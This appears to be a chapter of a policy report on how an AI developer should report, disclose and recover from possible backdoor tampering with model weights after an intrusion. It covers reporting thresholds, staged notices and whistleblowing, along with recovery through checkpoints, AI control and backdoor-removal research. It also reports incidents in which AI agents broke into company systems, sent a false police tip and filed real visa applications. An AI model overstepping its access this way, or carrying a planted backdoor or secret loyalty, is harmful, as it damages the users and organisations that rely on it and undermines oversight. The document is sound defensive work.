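We can calculate how likely tampering has to be for a report to be worthwhile if we can estimate two harms. Let C be the harm from a needless report, meaning one about a model that nobody altered. Let L be the harm from a missed report, meaning the damage that a report would have prevented if someone had altered the model. Let p be the probability of tampering, given everything the developer knows.

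If the developer reports, the report turns out to be needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it stays silent, the expected cost is pL. Reporting is cheaper when:

pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, so the developer should report when:

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a needless report costs everyone involved $2 million in staff time and checks (C), and a missed report costs $100 million (L). The threshold is then 2/102, or about 2%.

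The nine-day case starts from an assumed 10% probability of tampering, which a clean test lowers to about 4.5%. At that probability, staying silent has an expected cost of about $4.5 million, and reporting has an expected cost of about $1.9 million. The developer should therefore report even though its model passed the test.

The answer changes with the ratio between the two costs:

| L as a multiple of C | Report if p is above | Before the test (10%) | After a clean test (4.5%) |
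|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | No | No |
| 5 | 17% | No | No |
| 10 | 9.1% | Yes | No |
| 20 | 4.8% | Yes | No |
| 50 | 2.0% | Yes | Yes |
| 500 | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |

After the clean test, a report is worthwhile if a missed one would do more than about 21 times as much harm as a needless one. If the test would miss half of the backdoors an intruder might use, the probability of tampering is still about 7.3%, and the harm only has to be about 13 times as great.

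The first row shows that requiring tampering to be more likely than not, a 50% threshold, makes sense only if a needless report does as much damage as a missed one. That could be true of a research model that a few people use inside the company, but it is very unlikely for a model that writes software for banks.

The ratio also depends on the kind of report. A confidential note to a government office has much smaller downsides than a public announcement, so it can be justified at a lower probability, though it may also prevent less damage. If a report would prevent nothing, perhaps because the developer has already retired the model and warned everyone who used it, L is close to zero and the formula doesn't justify sending one.

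The formula leaves out a third option, which is to wait. Waiting can be sensible if a few more days of work might show whether the intruder altered anything, which is one reason many rules allow 72 hours. In the nine-day case, the developer has little reason to expect an answer from more work on the model, so waiting adds to the harm and is unlikely to improve the decision.

### Whose costs count

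A developer that counted only its own losses in the formula could get a very different result. Suppose a needless report would cost it $30 million, mainly because customers would move to a rival. Suppose a missed report would cause $100 million in damage, of which the developer would bear only $10 million and its customers and their customers the rest. Its threshold would be 30/(30 + 10), or 75%. At 4.5% it would stay silent, even though a report would be better for everyone taken together.

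Most of the $30 million the developer loses goes to its rival, so it is not a cost to society. This gap between private and public costs is the main economic reason to make reporting compulsory. It is also a reason to keep early reports confidential and protect the companies that send them, since both measures lower the developer's private cost without making the report less useful to a regulator.

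### The weakest number

The $2 million and $100 million are invented, but a company could estimate its real costs from past incidents and the number of its customers. Published experiments give at least a rough idea of a test's error rates. There is much less evidence for the prior, because nobody has a reliable count of how many intruders have reached a model's checkpoints or how many of them altered the checkpoints, and any count would miss undetected alterations.

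The SolarWinds intruders entered fewer than one in 100 of the organisations that had installed their altered update, which might suggest a prior of 1% that an intruder who reached a model tampered with it. But a frontier model is more like the update than like one of its recipients, and the intruders did alter the update, because they needed it to reach everyone. If the nine-day intruder came from a skilled state group with an interest in the model's users, a prior of 20% or even 50% might be defensible.

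If L is fifty times C and the test is the same clean one, the decision switches from silence to reporting at a prior between 4% and 5%. A developer that starts at 3% would stay silent and one that starts at 6% would report, but no investigator in the nine-day case could tell those two figures apart.

A developer that is unsure of the prior should lean towards reporting, because wrongly staying silent could cost far more than wrongly reporting. If the right prior was 1%, reporting after the clean test would cost about $1.6 million more, on average, than staying silent. If it was 50%, staying silent would cost about $28 million more than reporting. The developer should therefore average the possible priors, weighted by how likely it thinks each is, instead of choosing the most likely one. Suppose it thinks there is a 75% chance that the right prior is 1% and a 25% chance that it is 20%. The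 average is 5.75%, which a clean test lowers to about 2.5%, so the developer should report even though it thinks 1% is probably correct.

A legislature should be reluctant to let each developer choose its own prior probability of tampering, because a company that wants to stay silent can pick a low number and nobody can prove it wrong. A rule that presumes tampering based on the type of access would avoid this problem. A developer would have to report unauthorised write access to a model that people rely on unless it could rebut the presumption with records. Hashes from before the intrusion could do that, as could a complete log showing that the intruder wrote nothing, but a clean test alone could not.

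Such a rule would sometimes require developers to report an intruder who almost certainly had no interest in the model, such as a criminal looking for payment details. If a needless report costs $2 million and a missed one $100 million, the rule leaves the public better off even if 49 of every 50 reports are needless. The developer in the nine-day case would have to report unless it found an old list of hashes or could show that its training run never loaded an exposed file.

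## Whom to tell, and how to state what is not known

A developer that reports an exposure has to decide whom to tell first and how to describe a change to the model that may not have happened. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA treats affected parties, the government and the public as separate recipients. Possible tampering adds other developers to that list, because the same intruder may have entered their systems.

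### What each audience can do with an unconfirmed report

| Audience | What it can do before anyone confirms tampering | What it needs to know | Main risk of telling it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Compare the report with others, help identify the intruder, warn agencies that use the model | Dates, method of entry, models affected, test results | The report leaks, or reaches an office that does nothing with it |
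| Other developers | Search their own logs for the same intruder | The intruder's tools, network addresses and sign-in times | A rival uses the news to win customers |
| Customers and companies building on the model | Restrict the model, review its past work, keep their records | Model versions, dates and practical steps | They abandon a sound model |
| The public | Watch for harm and question decisions that relied on the model | A plain account of what is and isn't known | Alarm that nobody can act on |

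A government may know things the developer cannot find out. An intelligence agency might recognise the intruder's methods and know whether that group usually steals models or alters them, and sharing that would improve the developer's estimate of the probability of tampering. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a system in which a government agency could also coordinate an emergency containment after receiving a developer's notice. But FMF describes incident reporting as typically one-way, from industry to an authority, so a developer that wants information back should ask for it in the notice.

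The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering this to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Developers should find the right contact before they have anything to report. In the United States, that contact may soon change. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

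Customers may hold evidence that the developer lacks. If a contract prevents the developer from storing conversations, the customer may have the only copies and will delete them on its own schedule. Asking customers to keep those records takes little effort. Customers can also stop the model from running code or moving money without a person's approval, which is a sensible precaution whether or not the model has a backdoor.

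Many businesses use a model without dealing with its developer, because they bought a product that another company built on it. It isn't settled who should warn them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. Until those responsibilities are clear, a developer should ask its direct customers to pass the warning on, and publish an address where anyone can report odd behaviour by the model.

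The public can do the least with an unconfirmed report but may hear about the incident anyway. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### What an early notice can give away

Investigators often keep quiet so that they can watch an intruder who is still active. That reason is weak in the nine-day case, because the intruder's known access ended eight months ago. But a public announcement could prompt an intruder who planted a backdoor to use it before customers stop using the model. The developer should therefore give customers a chance to restrict the model before announcing the incident publicly. The developer can't rely on secrecy for long, because a warning to thousands of customers will leak, and the intruder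 may be one of them.

A detailed notice can also help other attackers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's models misused websites and other systems. It does not name the organisations that ran those systems, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) points out that reporting schemes built around harm give little help in weighing the benefits of sharing a weakness immediately against the risk of alerting more attackers. If the public learns that a model may have a backdoor, other people will start looking for the trigger. The list of tests the model passed is also sensitive and belongs in the confidential report.

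Whether a notice alarms customers needlessly depends largely on its wording. If the chance of tampering is 4.5%, about 21 out of 22 such notices will concern a model that nobody altered, and customers need to know that.

### Sending the notice in stages

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the Australian incident and its response to it. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said the company had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). A developer that waited to complete its investigation in the nine-day case might never report.

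In staged reporting, the developer sends a short first notice within days, containing what it knows and a date for the next update. It sends that update even if it has learned nothing new, because otherwise recipients can't tell whether the investigation has stalled or the developer has stopped reporting. If an earlier statement turns out to be wrong, the developer sends a correction that identifies the statement and explains what changed.

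Anthropic reported its summer incidents roughly this way. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own test records and found three occasions when its models had broken into real companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed the break-ins until that week. Anthropic notified the companies on Monday, July 27, and the public that Thursday. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stated that the analysis was still under way.

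On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January. According to SecurityWeek, the first review had scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a separate batch. Anthropic found that batch in August while preparing material for METR, the outside organisation investigating the incidents. A first notice should therefore describe what the developer searched as well as what it found. Unlike "three cases", the statement "three cases in these 141,000 transcripts" would still be true after someone found a fourth case elsewhere.

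Recipients also want to know who was watching before the discovery. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic in the test environments, whether network logs existed, and who was responsible for reviewing them. The office said the company had not answered this question before. The developer in the nine-day case should expect similar questions and answer them in its first notice if it can.

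A regulator may still investigate after receiving an early notice. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, but that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

### Occurrence, detection and notification

In the July incidents, Anthropic told the affected companies within days of finding out. It took longer to report the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which it made public in October. A Claude model sent the tip, about an unsolved murder, while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model sent the tip on July 18, Anthropic discovered it on September 28, and the police heard about it on October 7. The department's system had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective.

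The police complaint about a two-month delay covers both the 72 days Anthropic took to detect the tip and the nine more it took to report it. Only better monitoring of its models could have shortened the first delay.

An incident can also be spread over time. Another model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form, but when the copy failed to load, the model used the real form. Hoefer reports that it filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the State Department processed. If Anthropic had noticed the first applications in May, it could probably have prevented the later ones.

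The nine-day case needs one more date, for when the records ran out. With invented dates, the comparison looks like this:

| | False police tip (2026) | Nine-day case (2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | July 18 | March 2 to 10 |
| Loss of the last access logs | None known | June 8 |
| Detection | September 28 | November 8 |
| Notice to the first outside recipient | October 7 at the latest | November 10 |
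| Public disclosure | October 9 | After customers have had time to act |

A report that gave only the date of detection would make the nine-day case look like a recent intrusion with plenty of evidence. A report with all the dates shows that the developer acted two days after learning of it and that its logs had expired five months earlier.

### A first notice for the nine-day case

The notice below is for a government office that has agreed to keep it confidential. The test figures are the illustrative ones from the earlier calculation, and the other details are also invented.

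> **First notice of possible tampering with Model A**
> November 10, 2027
>
> **What we have established.** From March 2 to March 10, 2027, while we were still training Model A, an intruder with an engineer's stolen password could overwrite saved copies of its weights. We learned this on November 8 from a cloud provider, whose records show the sign-ins but not what the intruder did. We released Model A on April 20, and about 3,000 businesses use it. Model B, released on September 14, is a further-trained version of Model A. **What we have checked, and how.** The file that customers use matches a hash we recorded on March 29. Nobody has changed the file since then, but the match is not evidence of what happened from March 2 to 10. We also tested Model A's weights for signs of hidden behaviour and found none. In trials, this test caught about 60% of models with known backdoors and wrongly flagged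 about 5% of clean models. It may do worse against a skilled intruder. We have not yet tested Model B or searched stored conversations. **What we cannot determine.** We cannot tell whether the intruder changed anything. Our access logs for those days had all expired by June 8, and we know of no test that would settle the question. We put the chance of tampering at about 10% before testing and now put it at about 5%. Both figures are judgements, not measurements. **What would change our assessment.** A hash or backup made when we first saved an exposed copy would show whether anyone later altered that copy. Training records might show that we never used an exposed copy to produce Model A. Information about the intruder's identity or aims could raise or lower our estimate, and so could an unexplained action by either model. **What happens next.** We have disabled the stolen password, kept exact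 copies of both models and stopped deleting related records. We will warn customers on November 12 and send you an update on November 17, whether or not we have learned more. We would like to know if you have seen this intruder elsewhere.

The notice omits the sentence "we found no evidence of tampering", which would be true but too reassuring. It also does not call the model compromised, because the developer has established only that the intruder had access.

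The customers' version should keep the dates and the statement of what the developer cannot determine, but it can leave out the method of entry and the details of the test. It should add practical requests, such as keeping records of the model's answers and having a person review code the model wrote for sensitive systems. The 5% figure depends on a guess about the intruder, so whether to give it to customers is debatable. But a word like "unlikely" can mean one chance in three to one reader and one in a thousand to another, so a rough figure with an explanation is probably better. Other developers need the network addresses, tools and sign-in times, but nothing about the customers.

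### Playing down what the company knows

Being unsure about tampering doesn't justify being vague about the intrusion. In October 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, announced settlements with four victims of the SolarWinds intruders.

| Company | Penalty | What it knew, according to the SEC | What it told investors |
|---|---|---|---|
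| Unisys | $4 million | Two intrusions had led to the theft of gigabytes of data | Described such intrusions as a hypothetical risk |
| Avaya | $1 million | The intruder had also reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage | Mentioned access to a limited number of emails |
| Check Point | $995,000 | Intruders had entered its network | Described cyber risks in general terms |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | What kind of code the intruder took, and how many encrypted credentials it accessed | Left out both |

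Check Point is the security firm that later replayed the Qwen upload. None of the four admitted or denied the findings, and no court ruled on them. Two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because they thought some of the missing details would not have mattered to investors.

The developer in the nine-day case would repeat Unisys's mistake if it warned investors that an intruder "could" one day reach its models, because it knows that one already has. It does not know what happened next, and the warning should be just as specific about what remains unknown.

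The SEC sued SolarWinds itself, along with its head of security, in October 2023. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, including those about the company's first announcement of the attack. The SEC had argued that SolarWinds described the flaw as something attackers could exploit when it already knew of attacks on customers. The judge noted that the company was early in its investigation at the time, and found that the announcement had conveyed how serious the problem was. The judge allowed claims about an older description of SolarWinds' security, on its website, to proceed, but the SEC dropped them on November 20, 2025, and cannot bring them again.

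That ruling is some comfort to a company that sends an incomplete first notice in good faith, though it is one trial judge's view. It does not help a company that knows a fact and presents it as a possibility.

Securities law may also affect when the public learns of an incident. Since December 2023, most companies listed in the United States have had to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A 5% chance of a backdoor in a company's main product could well be material. A listed developer might then have to disclose the incident before its customers had finished restricting the model, unless the US attorney general approved a delay on national security or public safety grounds.

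### Alleging what nobody can check

A report can also go wrong by making an accusation that nobody can prove or disprove. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to the circuit boards of servers from Supermicro, an American manufacturer. The story relied on 17 unnamed sources and said almost 30 companies were affected, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Apple and Amazon. Supermicro's shares fell about 40% in a day.

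Supermicro hired an outside firm to test a sample of its boards, and in December it announced that the firm had found no malicious hardware. The test could not refute the story, because spies might have altered only the boards meant for certain customers. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021. Nobody has publicly shown one of the chips. With so many alleged victims, that counts heavily against the story, but Supermicro can't prove that no such chip existed.

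One altered board could have settled the dispute in Bloomberg's favour. A similar accusation about an AI model could be harder to resolve, because both sides might have the model and still disagree about whether it contained a backdoor. Anyone who makes such an accusation should separate what they observed from what they infer about its cause, and give investigators something to examine. Cohere's record of the Qwen upload was useful because Check Point could replay it and reach its own view.

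A developer's report about its own exposure is easier to check because it concerns access to a file, not what the file might do. The developer can keep that advantage by leaving its suspicions about the culprit out of the public notice. It can share those suspicions with the government, which may be able to test them.

### Sharing in confidence with other developers

The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement that lets several large developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, share information about threats. It covers unauthorised access to frontier models and manipulation of them, so it would apply to the nine-day case. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that details of how companies use the agreement are unclear.

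The Forum keeps this sharing separate from mandatory reporting and advises governments not to create rules under which one accidentally triggers the other. This concern is reasonable, because a security team that thinks a message to a rival might start a regulator's 72-hour reporting deadline will ask its lawyers first, and the message may arrive after the rival's logs have expired. But keeping the two separate means several developers could know about the same intruder while the government does not.

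Banerjee and Aarne recommend an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, established through the Department of Homeland Security, where developers and national security agencies would exchange threat information. Banks and other industries have had such centres since the late 1990s. Many security teams label messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, which sets how widely recipients may share them. A message marked TLP:RED is only for the people who receive it directly. Anyone may share a message marked TLP:CLEAR, the label on the October guidance. The first message about the nine-day case might be TLP:AMBER, which allows recipients to share it within their organisation and with clients who need it to protect themselves.

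Confidential reports are harder to verify for AI than for ordinary software, where others can usually inspect the relevant code. Bieringer and colleagues point out that AI developers tend to keep their models and data secret, so outsiders can't easily check a report. The researchers propose an independent third party to oversee AI security reporting and advise those affected. This body could compare confidential evidence from two rivals and tell both if they seem to have had the same intruder.

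Companies also want to know whether lawyers can use what they share against them. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims over certain threat information they share in the prescribed way. An intruder's network address clearly qualifies, but a statement that a model might contain a backdoor may not. The law lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and Congress revived it only temporarily, so a developer needs to check whether it is in force before relying on it.

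*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that each developer pay a sum at the start and get it back in instalments for participating in good faith. That would give a company a financial reason to report even when staying silent seemed less expensive. As with other safe harbours, the protection should not cover liability for the incident itself. The Hugging Face incident, for example, led to a lawsuit against OpenAI.

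### When the tamperer had permission

An exposure rule works only against people without authorisation, so it does not cover an employee whose job involves changing the weights. Banerjee and Aarne also include misaligned AI agents among the likely attackers, and a developer may have given such an agent the same access as its engineers. In these cases, the duty to report would depend on other evidence, such as a change that nobody approved or a colleague's account.

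The developer also has to be careful about who sees the notice before it goes out, because the tamperer may be on the team that trained the model and may be able to read the drafts or delete the logs. It is safer for a small group from another part of the company to copy the evidence first and handle contact with the government.

The hardest case is when a developer's leaders arrange for a model to be trained with a secret loyalty. There has been no intruder, every approval is in order, and the hashes match. Strictly, this isn't tampering, because the company authorised the change. The company will not report itself, so its customers depend on employees who speak out and on outside auditors.

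An employee's account could be more useful than extensive testing. Someone who had seen the training examples might know whom the model favoured and under what conditions. Lamerton and Roger's auditors needed to know both before their tests worked fairly well.

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on the investigation. Developers must also share the reports every quarter with senior executives and directors who are not accused of wrongdoing. But an engineer who notices strange training data while doing unrelated work may not be covered and may have to rely on general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

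The EU's AI Office opened a confidential whistleblower channel in November 2025, and EU whistleblower protection has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes whether reporters are anonymous among seven basic choices in designing a reporting system. Anonymity may not protect someone who reports a secret loyalty, because perhaps only five people saw the data. They also need protection from retaliation once the company guesses who they are.

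Whistleblowers can be mistaken or have a grudge, so someone independent has to check what they report. Outside scrutiny can help even before the auditor finds anything. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic came across the transcripts its own review had missed. To look for a loyalty that the company planted, auditors would need to choose which records to see, copy the model from the machines that serve customers, and interview staff without their managers present. They would also need to report to someone other than the executives they were investigating. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. If the framework covers only intruders and rogue employees, a company could pass even if its chief executive had ordered the loyalty.

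## When a suspect model can be trusted again

After reporting an exposure and warning its customers, a developer still has to decide what to do with the model. In the nine-day case, it can't wait for a test to show whether anyone tampered with the model. It can switch to another model, limit what the suspect one is allowed to do, or try to clean the suspect one without knowing whether it needs cleaning.

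### Replacing what nobody can clear

Barracuda (2023) says it found a flaw on May 19, 2023 in its email gateways, devices that screen incoming mail for malware, and patched all of them worldwide the next day. Krebs on Security (2023) reports that intruders had been using the flaw since October 2022. On June 6, Barracuda told customers to replace affected gateways "regardless of patch version level".

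The patch did not remove intruders who were already inside. In a statement that Techzine quotes, Barracuda said it was still finding active malware on some compromised gateways after further patches. It estimated that 5% of active gateways showed signs of intrusion and supplied free replacements.

In August, the FBI went further in *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023), calling the patches ineffective and telling customers to remove all the gateways immediately. Barracuda disagreed about the patch, and according to Cybersecurity Dive, neither Barracuda nor Mandiant had seen anyone exploit the flaw successfully since May 20. But both sides accepted that an intruder could still be inside a patched gateway. The FBI said the intruders often hid their traces, so scanning the gateway alone could easily miss them. It told owners to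 search their network logs, replace every password and certificate the gateway had held, and keep a forensic copy of the gateway.

Replacing the gateway might not have ended the intrusion. TechTarget reports that after Barracuda recommended replacement, Mandiant saw the group, which had apparently prepared for this, rush another implant onto selected targets. CISA's *Barracuda Networks Releases Update Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023) urged customers who had managed their gateways with powerful network accounts to check whether the intruders had moved into the rest of the network.

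This is a good precedent for replacing something that nobody can show is clean, but it only partly fits the nine-day case. Barracuda's advice was for gateways with signs of compromise, and the developer has no such signs. The FBI's broader advice fits better. Barracuda also had clean gateways ready to ship, while a developer may have no clean version of its model and may need months to make one.

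### Four ways to recover

| Response | What it removes | What it costs | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a checkpoint from before the exposure | Later changes to the weights | Repeating the training since then | Whether the intruder arrived earlier than anyone knows |
| Retrain from verified data | Every change to the old weights | A full training run | Whether the data and training software are clean |
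| Replace the model with an unrelated one | The suspect model | Switching, and perhaps worse performance | Whether the new model has a problem of its own |
| Keep the model with restricted uses | Nothing, but it limits the damage | Human review and lost features | Whether the model has a backdoor |

**Returning to a checkpoint** works only if the intruder could not have changed that checkpoint too. An older checkpoint is no safer if the intruder could write to the storage it was in. The developer needs a copy kept elsewhere, or a hash from before the intrusion. In the sample notice, going back to March 1 would mean repeating the work done in the about 50 days before the April 20 release. That would cost $120 million at the earlier assumed price of $2.4 million a day for 50,000 processors, although the last stages of training usually need fewer processors.

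**Retraining** requires verified data, meaning data whose source the developer knows and whose hashes match a record from before the intrusion. The developer would also have to leave out anything the suspect model wrote. Filtering can't verify training data. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that a filter that caught 99.9% of poisoned text would still let a backdoor through if the attacker planted 287 million tokens (words or parts of words), which is 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token training set.

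**Replacing the model** is easiest for customers, who can often switch to another company's model within days. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy from several developers so that staff can use one model to check another's work, which would also make switching easier. The developer could offer an older model that it finished before the intrusion and stored out of the intruder's reach, but not Model B, because it trained Model B from Model A.

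**Restricting the model** is what Banerjee and Aarne call AI control, which means using a model safely without assuming that it is sound. Their methods include monitoring outputs, limiting the model to narrow tasks, isolating it from other systems and reading its reasoning before it acts. Isolation can stop a model from sending files to a stranger, but it doesn't help when the answer itself is harmful, such as a program with a subtle security flaw that the customer then installs. The developer should therefore restrict the model by task, for example by not letting it write security-critical code.

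Suppose an altered model would do $1 billion of damage before its normal retirement. If a clean test leaves a 4.5% probability that the model was altered, the expected damage is $45 million. Returning to a checkpoint, at $120 million, would cost more than it saved, but restrictions that prevented 80% of the damage would save $36 million, minus their cost. Returning to the checkpoint would pay for itself only if the damage exceeded about $2.7 billion, which is conceivable for a model that writes software for banks and hospitals.

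Given these figures, the developer should restrict Models A and B now, move sensitive work to an unrelated model, and build its next model from a copy or a fresh start that the intruder could not have touched. It can then retire A and B early. Developers replace their models often, so this may require little more than releasing the next model sooner.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) ask whether backdoors can be removed from a model without knowing whether it has any, and without harming a clean model, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs. They include the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser helped define two years earlier.

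The method comes from a way of correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and has it add the two results. The u cancels out. Each attempt uses different inputs, so even without knowing which inputs go wrong, the user can repeat this many times and take the most common answer, which is almost certainly right.

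A backdoored model is similar, because it has to be accurate on most inputs or nobody would use it. The attacker can therefore corrupt only a small share of inputs, but can choose which ones. If the user can work out the answer to one question from the model's answers to random questions, it no longer matters which inputs the attacker chose.

The guarantee compares the cleaned model with a "canonical" one, a clean model that the defender defines without reference to the suspect one. In its strongest form:

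TV(cleaned, canonical) ≤ μ(s)

TV is the same 0-to-1 distance between populations of models that Bogdanov and colleagues used, and μ(s) is negligible for a large security parameter s. Whatever the attacker did to the original, the user ends up with practically the same model. The 2024 paper proves guarantees for three kinds of task:

- **Fourier-heavy functions.** These depend on a limited number of strong patterns in yes-or-no inputs, and they include shallow decision trees. The method uses the suspect model only to list the patterns that matter, then measures the strength of each from fresh, trusted examples. The result is a complete clean model.
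- **Linear functions.** The answer is a weighted sum of n inputs. The method picks two random points on a line through the question, gets the model's answers there and extends the line to the question. It repeats this and takes the median. Small errors grow by a factor of roughly n.
- **Polynomials of degree d.** The method is the same but uses d + 1 points and fits a curve. Errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)<sup>d</sup>. With 100 inputs and degree three that is roughly 700 million, so the suspect model must be almost exact on most inputs.

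The guarantee is weaker for the last two. Each answer falls within a set margin of the canonical one, but with the basic methods, the attacker can still influence the answer within that margin.

Users can check the model's average accuracy with a modest number of examples. They have to assume that the correct answers are close to one of these kinds of function, and the theorems also require inputs spread evenly over a known range. The assumption about correct answers is reasonable for some scoring formulas, but nobody has shown that good answers to written questions follow any such rule. Prompts are not spread evenly over any range, there is no obvious way to draw a line through three of them, and a prompt can have many good answers. Rewording a question several times and taking the most common answer may not be an adequate substitute. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a related technique,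 which queries a model at points near the original input, fails because an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood.

They call their results preliminary, and they leave open whether broader kinds of function would work and whether access to the weights would help. Any method also has to cost less than training a new model, or the developer might as well train one.

Later work on language models is experimental. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) edit a model's weights to suppress the internal activity that a trigger causes. This cut the success rate of backdoors that insert malicious code to 0%. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the success rate fell from 95% to 1% on average in a less common type of language model. Both methods require the trigger, which the developer in the nine-day case doesn't have.

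Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, put up to eight backdoors into each of six models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights, then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. This often disabled other backdoors too, while the same amount of training on ordinary text did not. In one model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also removed one that switched it to French. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other types. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a harmless backdoor and then removing it, in the hope of disabling an unknown one too.

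A developer could try this treatment cheaply on a copy of the model. If the treatment disabled half of the backdoors an intruder might have planted, the chance that the model still had a working one would fall from 4.5% to about 2.3%. Nobody knows whether half is the right figure for a frontier model, and the developer would have no way to tell whether the treatment had worked.

### What the model has already affected

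Retiring a model doesn't undo what it has already done, so the developer and its customers still have to look for four kinds of effect, each of which requires its own records.

| What the model may have affected | Record that identifies it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Versions trained further from its weights | The checkpoint each version started from | Treat them as exposed too |
| Other models trained on its output | Which model produced each training example, and how the new model learned from it | Leave the examples out of future training, and restrict or retrain the new model |
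| Code it wrote | The model version behind each change | Review the most sensitive code first |
| Evaluations it graded | The original answers and the grader's version | Have an unrelated model or a person grade them again |

The second row matters because hidden behaviour can pass between models through apparently harmless data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a second copy of the original model on number sequences from the first, which contained no names or French. The second model answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none of those with men's names.

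Whether a backdoor passes to the second model depends heavily on how that model learns. It can train on the first model's finished text, or it can copy the probabilities the first model gave to each possible next word, which contain much more information. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tried both methods with a backdoor that made a model refuse requests. After training on text, the second model refused at most 3% of triggered requests, but after copying probabilities it refused up to 85.5%. The French result also came from copying probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues did transfer a backdoor using only sampled numbers, but they needed 4.5 million sequences, though a frontier developer may well generate that much text.

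Screening the data for suspicious content may not help. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering by meaning may not control what a model inherits, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) says the main danger is traits that nobody thought to test for. This kind of transfer has mostly required two models with the same starting weights, so the developer should first check models that share a base with Model A. Partly for this reason, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each piece of synthetic data.

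Code is harder to trace because it belongs to customers. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional scenario, companies and the government treat every system updated in the previous nine months as compromised and rewrite years of software. That would be excessive at a 4.5% chance of tampering. At the earlier rate of 10,000 lines a week, a customer would have about 290,000 lines from Model A by November 8. Reviewing them all at 200 lines an hour would take 1,450 hours. If 5% of the lines handle passwords, payments or access rights, reviewing only those would take about 73 hours. But the customer can find the model's lines only if it kept a record of them.

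Evaluations are easy to overlook. Developers often use one model to grade another, and a grader with a secret loyalty could pass answers it should have failed. If the developer used Model A's grades only to decide whether to release Model B, grading the stored answers again is enough. If the grades were used as rewards in training, regrading can't undo their effect on Model B's weights. Test scores can also mislead. Mansurov and colleagues found that a small model's score on a science test rose from 50% to 57% after it learned from a model trained on that test's practice questions, although the small model never saw those questions.

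### Closing a report without an answer

The nine-day report might never close if someone first had to settle whether the intruder altered the model. It could instead close once the developer has finished the work that can still make a difference, with a record of the remaining doubt and what would reopen the case. The EU's Code already lets a provider resolve an incident without finding its cause, and American officials can record the same kind of doubt about secret keys.

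The objection is that such a report is closed formally without settling whether the model was altered. With 300 exposure reports a year, a regulator would have 1,500 unresolved cases after five years, and any of them might be reopened. Customers might keep avoiding a model that probably nobody altered. The doubt could also extend to each new model that learns from that one. Conversely, a regulator may fear that a developer allowed to close a case while doubt remains would do so on the first day.

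Both worries are reasonable, and the answer to both is to tie closure to work that an outsider can check. In the nine-day case, the developer should first have:

- searched for old hashes, backups and training records, and listed where it looked;
- moved sensitive work off Models A and B, and set a retirement date for both;
- identified the later models and evaluations that depended on either of them;
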